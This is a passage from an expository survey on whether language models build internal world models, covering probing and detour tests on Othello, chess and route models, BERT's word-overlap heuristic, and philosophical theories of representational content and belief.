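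They also tested detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, always leaving a possible route to the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time when they replaced half the turns.

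A driver who had a map and knew their position could recover from a wrong turn. But the first model was trained on shortest routes, which contain no wrong turns, so the detours took it far outside its training data. It may still have represented the right intersection in its activations but failed to use that information in later layers. Running the location probe after each detour would show whether the model had lost track of its position.

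The two Othello-GPT models that Li and colleagues trained performed differently on the same tests. The model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction, and at least 96% of its games remained legal at every detour rate tested. The championship model scored 0.00 for compression, and random detours on 10% of moves left 5% of its games legal.

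Part of the championship model's compression score may not reflect an error. In human games, the opening can be evidence of the players' skill, so the best predictions may differ between two openings that reach the same board. Even an ideal predictor of human moves might therefore fail the compression test. Differences in skill can't explain the illegal moves after detours, though.

Large language models also gave inconsistent answers to logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models scored 53%. These models are now old. The test also relied on their written answers, so it can't show whether the error was in an internal state or in the reasoning that followed.

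The training objective may be partly responsible for poor compression. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers to predict several tokens ahead on routes through artificial graphs. On random graphs, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the similarity of activations for histories with the same position and goal, which should match, from 0.29 to 0.44. It also raised the similarity for histories with the same goal but different positions, which should stay distinct, from 0.11 to 0.30.

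Zhong and colleagues show how this can happen in a simple linear model trained on two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D, which neither route contains. To correct this, they penalise differences between the activations the network predicts and the ones it later computes. They report that this makes the network's routes through Manhattan more robust to disturbances.

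### From orbits to forces

Detours test whether a model can still produce routes when conditions change. A world model should also help with new tasks that depend on the same state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an "inductive bias probe", which examines the model's behaviour rather than its activations. They fine-tune the model itself on a small dataset whose labels depend only on the true state, then examine its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many such datasets so that the results don't depend on one choice of labels.

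Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state for input $x$, and let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. For labels of 0 or 1, the two basic measures are

$$R = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$D_{\text{state}} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

The first is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction. The second is high if inputs in different states tend to get different predictions. In the reported results, a perfect score is 1, and an uninformative model would score 0.

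Their main experiment concerns the step from Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, to Newton, who explained them with a law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

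$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To find out what law the model's predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted them. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true state produced Newton's law every time.

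The comparison gives the second model an advantage, because that model received the masses directly. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass. But when a sun is much heavier than its planets, a planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the mass is hard to infer from a list of positions. Acceleration would be a fairer target than force, because changes in position determine it.

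Missing masses don't explain everything, though. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer on orbits from our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces. Each planet's mass is constant, so the model could have learned one multiplier per planet, but its force predictions were still poor. Evidently, it could predict orbits extremely well without an internal state it could easily reuse to calculate forces.

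They found a similar gap in Othello. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not helped with new tasks that depended on the board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group boards by which moves are legal. They fine-tuned Mamba, a different kind of network, to predict the whole board. When it got some discs wrong, the board it predicted often still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. All the models they tested were more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. As the compression argument implies, training on moves favours the distinctions that help predict moves.

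These results are compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT, which changed what a trained network did on its original task. Fine-tuning changes the network, and a small dataset may not be enough to connect new outputs to a board that the network already represents. These models were also weaker, since their top moves were legal only about 90% of the time. On Harding's account, a state can represent the board relative to one task and not another. But the results are a problem for the view that a single representation of the board explains success at every task that depends on it.

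### Chess against an adversary

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* describes a more aggressive version of the detour test. A transformer trained on chess games plays black. White is a program that always makes legal moves but tries to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest version chooses the legal move after which the transformer gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the transformer ever makes an illegal move.

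The researchers trained 24 transformers, using six collections of games and four training objectives. They tested each one from 1,000 openings taken from its training data. The table shows how often two of them made an illegal move at some point in a game. Both learned by ordinary next-token prediction, one from 10 million random games and the other from 16 million human games on the website Lichess.

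| How white chooses its moves | Random games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer's own preferred legal move | 17% | 29% |
| At random | 67% | 11% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% |
| To make the decoded board wrong | 54% | about 6% |

In ordinary games, the transformers trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Even at that rate, a player who makes 70 moves will make an illegal one in about 16% of games. The 17% in the first row is therefore unsurprising, but the 97% shows that the transformer fails in many legal positions. Some failures in the wider study may have a simpler cause, since many of the transformers suddenly became unreliable once a game was longer than any in their training data.

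The transformer trained on human games seems safer, but its advantage depended on familiar positions. The strongest attack succeeded 67% of the time when games began with 20 random legal moves, and 86% with 60. The rules of chess are the same in these positions, so the model had not learned rules that apply to every board.

The researchers also trained linear probes to decode the board. In one of their attacks, white chose the moves that made the decoded board least accurate. This attack should have been effective if the model relied on the decoded board, but it worked less often than random moves. Training the model to predict both the board and the next move made little difference. The changes to an activation that would improve the decoded board were also nearly perpendicular to those that would improve the model's prediction of the next move.

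They conclude that decoded boards have no causal role in most of the models. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, because the probes used only the last layer. After that layer, the network only converts the activation into token probabilities. If earlier layers had already used the board to find legal moves, a copy of the board in the last layer would have no further effect. Edits to Othello-GPT also worked poorly when they began in the last few layers. Editing the board in the middle layers of the chess models would be a better test.

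The illegal moves themselves are more informative, because if the model makes them due to representing the wrong board, they should often be legal on the decoded board. For the model trained on 10 million random games, this was true of only 14% of the illegal moves in the attack on the board, so most of its errors probably came from how it chose moves rather than from a wrong board. For models trained on half a million games, the share was between 26% and 58%, so wrong boards could account for more of their errors.

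### Local rules that compute a board

Vafa and colleagues relate their results to two studies that examined computations inside networks and described them as "bags of heuristics". One study reverse-engineered Othello-GPT and found evidence that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of it. The decoded state of a tile also strengthened and weakened several times across the layers, which would make sense if separate rules contributed to it. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had only the collection of rules.

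In Othello, a local rule might be that if a player moves to C5 while the opponent has a disc on D5 and the player has one on E5, then D5 changes colour. This rule is correct whatever is on the rest of the board. 960 such rules, one for each line from a playable tile to a disc that could enclose others, are enough to get every colour change right. A large collection of local rules can therefore compute the board as accurately as one general algorithm if the rules cover every case.

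In the other study, Nikankin and colleagues found a similar collection of heuristics in a model doing arithmetic. Rough rules could combine to produce an exact answer, as in this invented example, where a model adds 47 and 38. One rule could place the sum between 80 and 88 because both numbers are in the upper half of their tens. Another could give a final digit of 5 because the numbers end in 7 and 8. Only 85 satisfies both rules, although neither computes the sum.

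Heuristics and representations can therefore coexist. The rules may describe how Othello-GPT computes the state of D5, while the edits show that later layers use that state. Finding that a network uses many local rules shows that it lacks a representation of the board only if those rules produce moves directly, without first computing the board's state.

But gaps in the patchwork limit what the board can explain. Suppose a network lacks the rules for moves that enclose more than three discs. After such a move, its internal board would show some discs in their old colours, and the network would predict moves that fit this wrong board. The board would explain both its successes and its failures. Now suppose another network uses the board in the first half of the game and other rules in the second half. Its predictions might be just as accurate, but the board would explain only some of them.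 An experimenter who tests only typical positions can't tell these networks apart. Detours and adversarial moves help find the failures, and probes and edits can then show whether the internal board was wrong too.

### When every word overlaps

The hardest cases are those where a model uses a heuristic that reliably correlates with the property it is supposed to detect. Yetman discusses a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues in which BERT had to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. BERT often relied on a lexical-overlap heuristic, treating a premise as entailing any hypothesis made up of its words. This gives the right answer for "The lawyer and the judge laughed" and "The judge laughed", but the wrong one for "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT did well on common datasets, where the heuristic usually works, and failed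 on sentences designed to break it.

Yetman asks whether BERT represents the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. His answer depends on the task, because he judges robustness only by cases relevant to the task. He finds BERT's behaviour robust enough for the heuristic to be part of a representational explanation of why it does well on the common datasets. Its failures elsewhere matter much more if the question is whether BERT understands language.

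This answers a question about robustness but doesn't establish what BERT represents. Suppose an activation is high when all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, and low otherwise. On the common datasets, the activation would carry information about entailment. Removing that information would make BERT's answers worse, and switching the activation from high to low would change BERT's answer from "entails" to "does not entail". An experimenter with only these results could conclude that the activation represents entailment.

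This conclusion does not follow under Harding's control condition, because any change to entailment here also changes word overlap. Swapping the lawyer and the judge in a sentence separates the two properties, since the reversed sentence has the same words but the original does not entail it. If the activation stays high for the reversed sentence, it is tracking word overlap.

A system can follow a rule without representing it. Maha can turn right every time without representing a rule about right turns, and BERT's later layers can convert a high activation into "entails" without any state that represents the connection between overlap and entailment. The simplest description is that BERT represents overlap and uses it as a substitute for entailment. This explains why it answers correctly on the common datasets but wrongly about the judge, where the activation correctly represents the overlap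 but the verdict is false.

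## What the internal states are about

Harding's tests start from a property the experimenter chooses. Suppose an experimenter chooses latitude, shows that a model's activations carry information about the latitudes of cities, and shows by carefully editing the activations that the model's answers depend on this information. The same activations probably also carry information about which words appear near each city's name, because people write about neighbouring cities in similar ways. An experimenter who had chosen that property might have reported the same success. A state could therefore pass all three tests, and we still would not know whether it represents the world or patterns in text.

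A theory of content explains what makes a representation about one thing and not another. Philosophers developed the main theories for people and other animals. These theories are hard to apply to a language model because everything it learns about the world comes through text.

### The grounding problem

In 1990, Stevan Harnad argued that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more words. Millière and Buckner point out that a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position. Bender and Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers, much as the other would have. The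 octopus has no experience of coconuts, for example, and no way to connect the word "coconut" with the object. Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't understand the messages, and that language models don't understand text either.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent. If one of the speakers invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what the speakers will say about it. But the story leaves unclear whether the octopus has internal states that mirror the catapult's structure. They also suggest that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about what produced a text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They point out that the problem is less general than it looks, because some models process images as well as text.

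Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate question from whether its internal states do. According to Saul Kripke's theory of names, "Paris" refers to Paris because a chain of uses leads back to an original act of naming. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words could refer in this way if the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. But a person who speaks no French can read a French sentence aloud, and the sentence may well be meaningful without the speaker having any matching thoughts. Likewise, a model's "Paris" could refer to Paris even if none of its activations represented the city.

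### Information that arrives through text

In 1981, Fred Dretske based representation on information. By his definition, a state carries the information that $p$ if, under suitable background conditions, $p$ is certain given the state:

$$P(p \mid \text{state}) = 1$$

Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of $p$, or use entropy, as Harding does. None of these definitions requires $p$ to cause the state. Goldstein and Levinstein borrow the example of a barometer, which represents a coming storm even though a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A model's activations can also carry information about cats, because cats lead people to write about them and this text shapes the activations.

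In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) sees a significant obstacle in how often people talk about things that are absent, past, false or fictional. The word "coconut" is therefore poor evidence that a coconut is near the speaker. This objection is strongest for states that would have to track passing events. Tokyo's latitude, by contrast, does not change, so activations across a list of city names can carry information about latitude even if nobody who wrote about Tokyo was there at the time.

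It is harder to say why the content should be the world and not the text in between. Let $W$ be a fact about the world, $T$ the text about it and $h$ an activation. If everything in $h$ that bears on $W$ came through $T$, a basic result in information theory gives

$$I(W;h) \leq I(T;h)$$

Suppose a collection of texts is right 90% of the time about whether a city is a capital, and a model's internal state matches the texts 95% of the time, with independent errors. The state then matches the facts 86% of the time. If half the cities are capitals and errors are equally likely for capitals and other cities, the state carries about 0.71 bits of information about the texts and 0.42 bits about the facts.

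A state does not necessarily represent whatever it carries the most information about. That rule would imply that all the states in this model represent text. It would also wrongly imply that people looking at a cat see only patterns on their retinas, because everything they learn about the cat by looking at it comes through their eyes.

Information alone also can't explain how a state could be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Dretske proposed that the information a state carries at the end of a learning period determines its content, so the state can occur later when that content is false. For a language model, the learning period is training, so a state's content would depend on what training taught the model to track.

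### Two games with the same transcripts

Structural theories start from relations among internal states. A set of states corresponds structurally to a set of things if there is a pairing $f$ that preserves some relation:

$$R(a,b) \iff S(f(a), f(b))$$

For example, $R$ might hold between activations that are close together, and $S$ between colours that look alike. The activations for colour terms that researchers compared with CIELAB come close to meeting this condition. So do Llama-2's activations for places, if we allow for distortion.

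The usual objection is that such correspondences are too easy to find. Williams imagines that the distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, yet the frog doesn't represent the asteroids. Even when the match isn't a coincidence, the same states may match more than one thing.

Suppose a building contains 64 lamps, scattered across its floors in no particular order. Each lamp has a label from A1 to H8 and can be off, red or green. Two players take turns switching on a lamp, following the rules of Othello, written using only the labels. For example, if the red player switches on C5 while D5 is green and E5 is red, D5 turns red.

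Lists of moves from this game look exactly like lists of Othello moves. Two networks that started with the same weights and trained on the same lists would end up identical, whichever game the lists came from. Probes for "mine" and "yours" would be equally accurate in both, and editing D5 would change their predictions in the same way, even though one network's lists came from discs on a board and the other's came from lamps that may be far apart. Goldstein and Levinstein accept the general point that structure does not always settle which of several things a state refers to.

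Under an informational theory, the origin of the lists settles whether the states are about discs or lamps. The championship version of Othello-GPT learned from games that people played, so its states carry information about the discs in those games. Nobody has played the lamp game, so the states can't carry information about its lamps. This answer is less satisfying for the synthetic version, because a computer program generated its games. The only board was a set of values in the computer's memory, and like the lamps, those values needn't be laid out in rows.

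### When a correspondence explains success

Most structural theorists add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds at something. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong excitatory connections with each other. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can use these connections to find a short route before the rat moves. If so, the rat reaches its goal because the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

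A system exploits a relation only if its processing depends on that relation. If slight differences in the colours of a person's neurons matched some pattern in the environment, the match would explain nothing, because no process in the brain responds to those colours. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provide some evidence that language models respond to relations between activations. They studied how models name the capital of a country, and found that certain layers add a vector that changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector during other prompts moved the output from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it made the capital more probable without making it the top answer.

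The correspondence with a particular thing must also matter for success, and whether it does depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Harding lets the experimenter choose the task, whereas Williams thinks a system's history should determine it.

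Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's internal states are about facts or about patterns in text. The experimenter would first change the model's activations so that the relations among them more closely matched the real pairings of countries and capitals. Separately, the experimenter would change the activations so that those relations more closely matched the most common pairings in text. Australia, for example, may appear more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. If a model trained only to predict text made better predictions after the first change than after the second, it would probably be using the correspondence with the facts. The outcome would depend on the prompts, though, because "Sydney" is a good prediction in much writing about Australia but a poor one after "The capital of Australia is".

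Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of this experiment. They trained probes for the latitude and longitude of cities and moved activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Moving the activations away made two language models much worse at saying which country a city was in, and moving them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, although the models' training had only rewarded predicting text. The researchers also didn't test changes that matched patterns in text, so the study can't show which correspondence the models exploited.

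Exploitation also doesn't settle whether the internal states are about the discs or the lamps. If the task is to predict the next label, a close match with either game explains success equally well. We would need a reason to say the task involves one game and not the other.

### Meaning from connections

Functional role theories avoid this problem by not treating reference as basic. On these theories, a concept gets its content from its connections with other concepts, such as the inferences people draw to and from it. Millière and Buckner report that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view of language models in 2022, pointing out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. Text is rich evidence of these connections because people use them when they write, so a model could learn them without encountering the things the words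 refer to.

Musker and Pavlick tested one such set of connections in 2023. According to one theory, people deciding whether a word like "mop" applies to an object consider its physical structure, what someone does with it, why someone made it and what the user wants, and they give the first two more weight. In one of the test stories, quoted by Goldstein and Levinstein, a woman attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and a man later uses it for the same purpose. GPT-4 judged such objects much as people did. It was less likely to apply the word when there was a fault in any of the four, and faults in structure or use mattered more. Musker and Pavlick didn't conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models of objects, because they had studied only its answers.

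Ellie Pavlick's 2023 survey of the wider debate covers both the view that internal roles are enough for meaning and the view that meaning needs a connection to the outside world, according to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024).

Millière and Buckner list several problems for functional role theories. If every connection contributes to a concept's content, any change to the network changes the meaning of everything in it. A model that learned one new fact about mops would no longer mean quite the same thing by "justice". It is also hard to derive a sentence's truth conditions from a set of connections. Statistical associations between words may not be the inferential connections these theories require. "Salt" is strongly associated with "pepper", but nothing about pepper follows from a statement about salt.

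The lamp game shows that a role theory limited to the network does not settle what would make the network's states true. The states have the same connections to each other whichever game produced the training data, so on this theory they have the same content. A supporter could accept this and say that the states represent an abstract game, which can be played with either discs or lamps. For the states to be about discs, their role would have to extend beyond the network, for example through a camera pointed at a board. Ned Block's original version of the theory included sensory inputs and behaviour, so it is hard to apply to models that handle only text.

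### What training selects for

According to teleosemantic theories, which go back to Ruth Millikan's work in the 1980s, what a state represents depends on its function, and its history determines that function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the animal's ancestors survive. These theories easily explain how a state can misrepresent something, since things can fail to perform their function.

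Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of selection, because it keeps weights that lower the loss. Unlike random mutation, gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this difference doesn't matter, because either process gives a clear sense of what the system is supposed to do.

It is harder to decide exactly what a process selected for. Toads snap at small, dark, moving objects, which are usually flies. Karen Neander holds that the toad's perceptual state represents a small, dark, moving object. Shea, whom Williams follows, says of a similar case that a frog fails at its task if it catches a dark object that isn't a fly or isn't nutritious. Snapping became stable in frogs because it got them food, not because the objects were dark. The same choice arises for language models, whose internal states might represent patterns in text, which correspond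 to the dark objects, or facts about the world, which correspond to the flies.

Williams argues that when a model learns by predicting text, the probability of the words drives the changes to its weights. Training favours the most likely continuation of a sentence even if it is false. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, likewise concludes that the states of such models represent statistics about which words occur together.

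The training objective alone does not establish that conclusion, since training could select for states that track the world as a means of predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein make this point, and Williams gives an example. A model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might first compute the true capital and then adjust its answer to fit the writer. Part of the model would then have the function of matching the facts, even though the overall task was to predict words.

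This gives teleosemanticists a way to choose between the two games. If the board that produced the training games explains why the network's states led to good predictions, the states can have the function of tracking that board. But someone who follows Neander's approach might say that the states respond only to patterns in the labels, which are the same in both games.

Further training on human ratings could change what a model's internal states are about. Raters prefer some responses because they are accurate or helpful, so Williams argues that the meaning of a response now affects which dispositions survive. Millière and Buckner describe a similar argument by Mollo and Millière, who hold that fine-tuning on human preferences can select states for their contribution to factually accurate answers. On this view, a model can represent the world without ever processing an image or having a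 robot body, and adding either would not be enough, because representing the world depends on whether training selected for it.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disagrees about what fine-tuning achieves, concluding that it redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings. In the Kraków example, if the raters haven't heard about the new capital either, they will rate "Warsaw" highly and mark "Kraków" as an error. The ratings follow what the raters believe, even when their beliefs are false.

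A defender of Mollo and Millière's view could reply that the facts explain the beliefs. Most people believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is. Similarly, a teacher marks a child's geography test according to the teacher's own beliefs, but it would be strange to conclude that the child learns about those beliefs and not about Poland.

The comparison with frogs, however, supports the ICML paper. A frog gets no food from catching a pebble that looks like a fly, so selection favours catching food rather than just any dark object. Training, by contrast, rewards answers that match raters' beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. The child is different because they can later travel to Poland or consult an up-to-date atlas and find out that the teacher was wrong. The argument also depends on how the ratings are made. If raters check answers against reliable records, the ratings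 will follow the facts more closely. If a computer runs the model's code and rewards the model only when the code works, nobody's belief about the code affects the reward.

On historical theories, fine-tuning could change what a model's state represents without changing the state or its effects in later layers. For example, the state might represent patterns in text before fine-tuning and facts about capitals afterwards, because fine-tuning gave it a new reason to persist. No probe or intervention on the finished model could detect this change, so an experimenter would also have to study the training process.

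### One state and several theories

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They find evidence that models' internal states meet five conditions drawn from leading theories: a state should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents and result from a selection process.

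However, much of this evidence comes from different models and different states. Othello-GPT is the main evidence for information and causal effects, GPT-3's answers about colours and directions are evidence for structure, and the selection argument applies to training in general. To show that a model represents the world according to all these theories, a researcher would have to find one state that meets all five conditions for the same content. The tile states in Othello-GPT come closest, but the lamp game shows that even their content depends on how we interpret the history of the training data.

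Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge some of these limits. They discuss negative results, such as the incoherent street maps that Vafa and colleagues found, and they allow that the conditions come in degrees, so a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them slightly. Their argument is strongest against the claim that no system trained on text could represent anything outside text, because such a system could do so in some way under each theory they discuss.

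### Whether content needs a further fact

Pragmatists about representation think these theories require too much. They hold that describing a state as a representation is justified if the description helps us explain what the system does. Nothing else has to determine what the state is really about. To explain why an edit to D5 changes Othello-GPT's predictions, we can say that the state represents D5 as "mine" without deciding whether it is about discs or lamps. But we would have to mention discs to explain why the network could help someone win at Othello.

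Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, apply a related form of pragmatism to world models. A realist expects every sufficiently capable system to converge on the one true structure of the world, while a pragmatist expects each system to represent the differences that matter for its own goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is but has no use for a model of every particle. Bosch and colleagues think pragmatism is the more useful view in neuroscience. It also fits the Othello models that tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. But a realist about content could accept this form of pragmatism, since it is a view about which differences a system should represent.

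Pragmatism about content makes errors harder to explain. If the right description of an internal state depends on what we want to explain, then so does whether "Warsaw" is a mistake after Poland's capital moves. One researcher could say that the model misrepresents Poland, another could say that it correctly represents what people write, and neither would be wrong. This may be acceptable to someone studying a mechanism, but someone who relies on the model's answers needs to know whether they match the facts, however researchers describe the state behind them.

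Inferentialists reject the search for meaning inside the model. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) draws on Robert Brandom's account of meaning as part of a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. A person who says that Kraków is the capital of Poland takes on a commitment. Others can challenge the claim, ask for evidence and hold the speaker responsible if it is false. A model's sentences enter this practice, but only people assess and answer for them. Fenoglio argues that making a commitment depends on a speaker's position in the practice, so no discovery about a model's abilities or internal states could show that it makes one. Whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position remains open.

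This account is more convincing for assertions than for the states inside a system. Rats don't ask each other for reasons, but place cells help explain how they navigate. An inferentialist who accepts that explanation can also accept that an activation represents a tile in Harding's sense, while denying that the model means anything by "C5". One who rejects it needs another explanation of how rats navigate.

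### What belief adds

An activation could represent Warsaw as the capital of Poland without the model believing that it is. The same activation might occur when the model continues a novel set in an imaginary Poland. To believe something is to take it to be true, and to rely on it when deciding what to do. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a state that marks a claim as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

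- Accuracy: the state should usually mark true claims as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the marks should be consistent with each other and cover logical combinations of claims.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding the state should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in the way that a system relies on its beliefs.

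Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy isn't enough, as their earlier experiments with negated sentences showed. Researchers can score a probe only on claims whose truth they already know, and truth in such claims correlates with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

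Researchers can test whether a system is coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system that gives "even" a probability of 0.7 should give "odd" 0.3. It should also give the same probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". In 2022, Burns and colleagues built a method that uses coherence to detect beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein found it fragile. Coherence also can't identify beliefs on its own, because many other properties are coherent too. For example, the claims that are true in a consistent work of fiction are as coherent as the claims that are true in reality.

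The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed for positive and negative statements. The success of the classifier in *Truth is Universal* suggests a more uniform code may exist. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently in every subject, but researchers would then have no way to find out what it believes about a new subject.

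It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of a belief than whether it uses one of grammatical number. Changing the represented subject from singular to plural should make a plural verb more likely, but the effect of changing a belief depends on everything else the model is doing. Suppose a user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an edit marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, a helpful model should recommend the newspaper, while a model trying to get the user wet should stop steering them away from the umbrella. Without knowing what the model is trying to do, an experimenter can't say which change would count as evidence of belief.

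Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use criteria roughly correspond to Harding's Information and Use. They don't list misrepresentation separately, because a state that marks claims as true or false can always mark one wrongly. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no general counterpart in Harding's account, because a belief has to fit with other beliefs, while a state can represent a noun as plural without being consistent with any other state.

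Many philosophers also connect belief with desire and action. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models have representations but leave open whether they have beliefs, largely because small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Systems that plan a programming task, write the code and revise it when tests fail are better candidates for having beliefs, because we can naturally describe them as believing the code has a fault and wanting to fix it. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and their behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from training and prompts rather than a stable set of desires.

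The dispute about fine-tuning also matters here. If the ICML paper is right, a state that seems to mark claims as true may instead mark them as what people believe. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy test can't easily separate the two, because it uses well-settled claims that most informed people accept. A better test would use claims that most people get wrong but that the model could work out from other information in its training data. If the state followed the evidence in those cases, and the model relied on it, that would be better evidence that the state represented truth.
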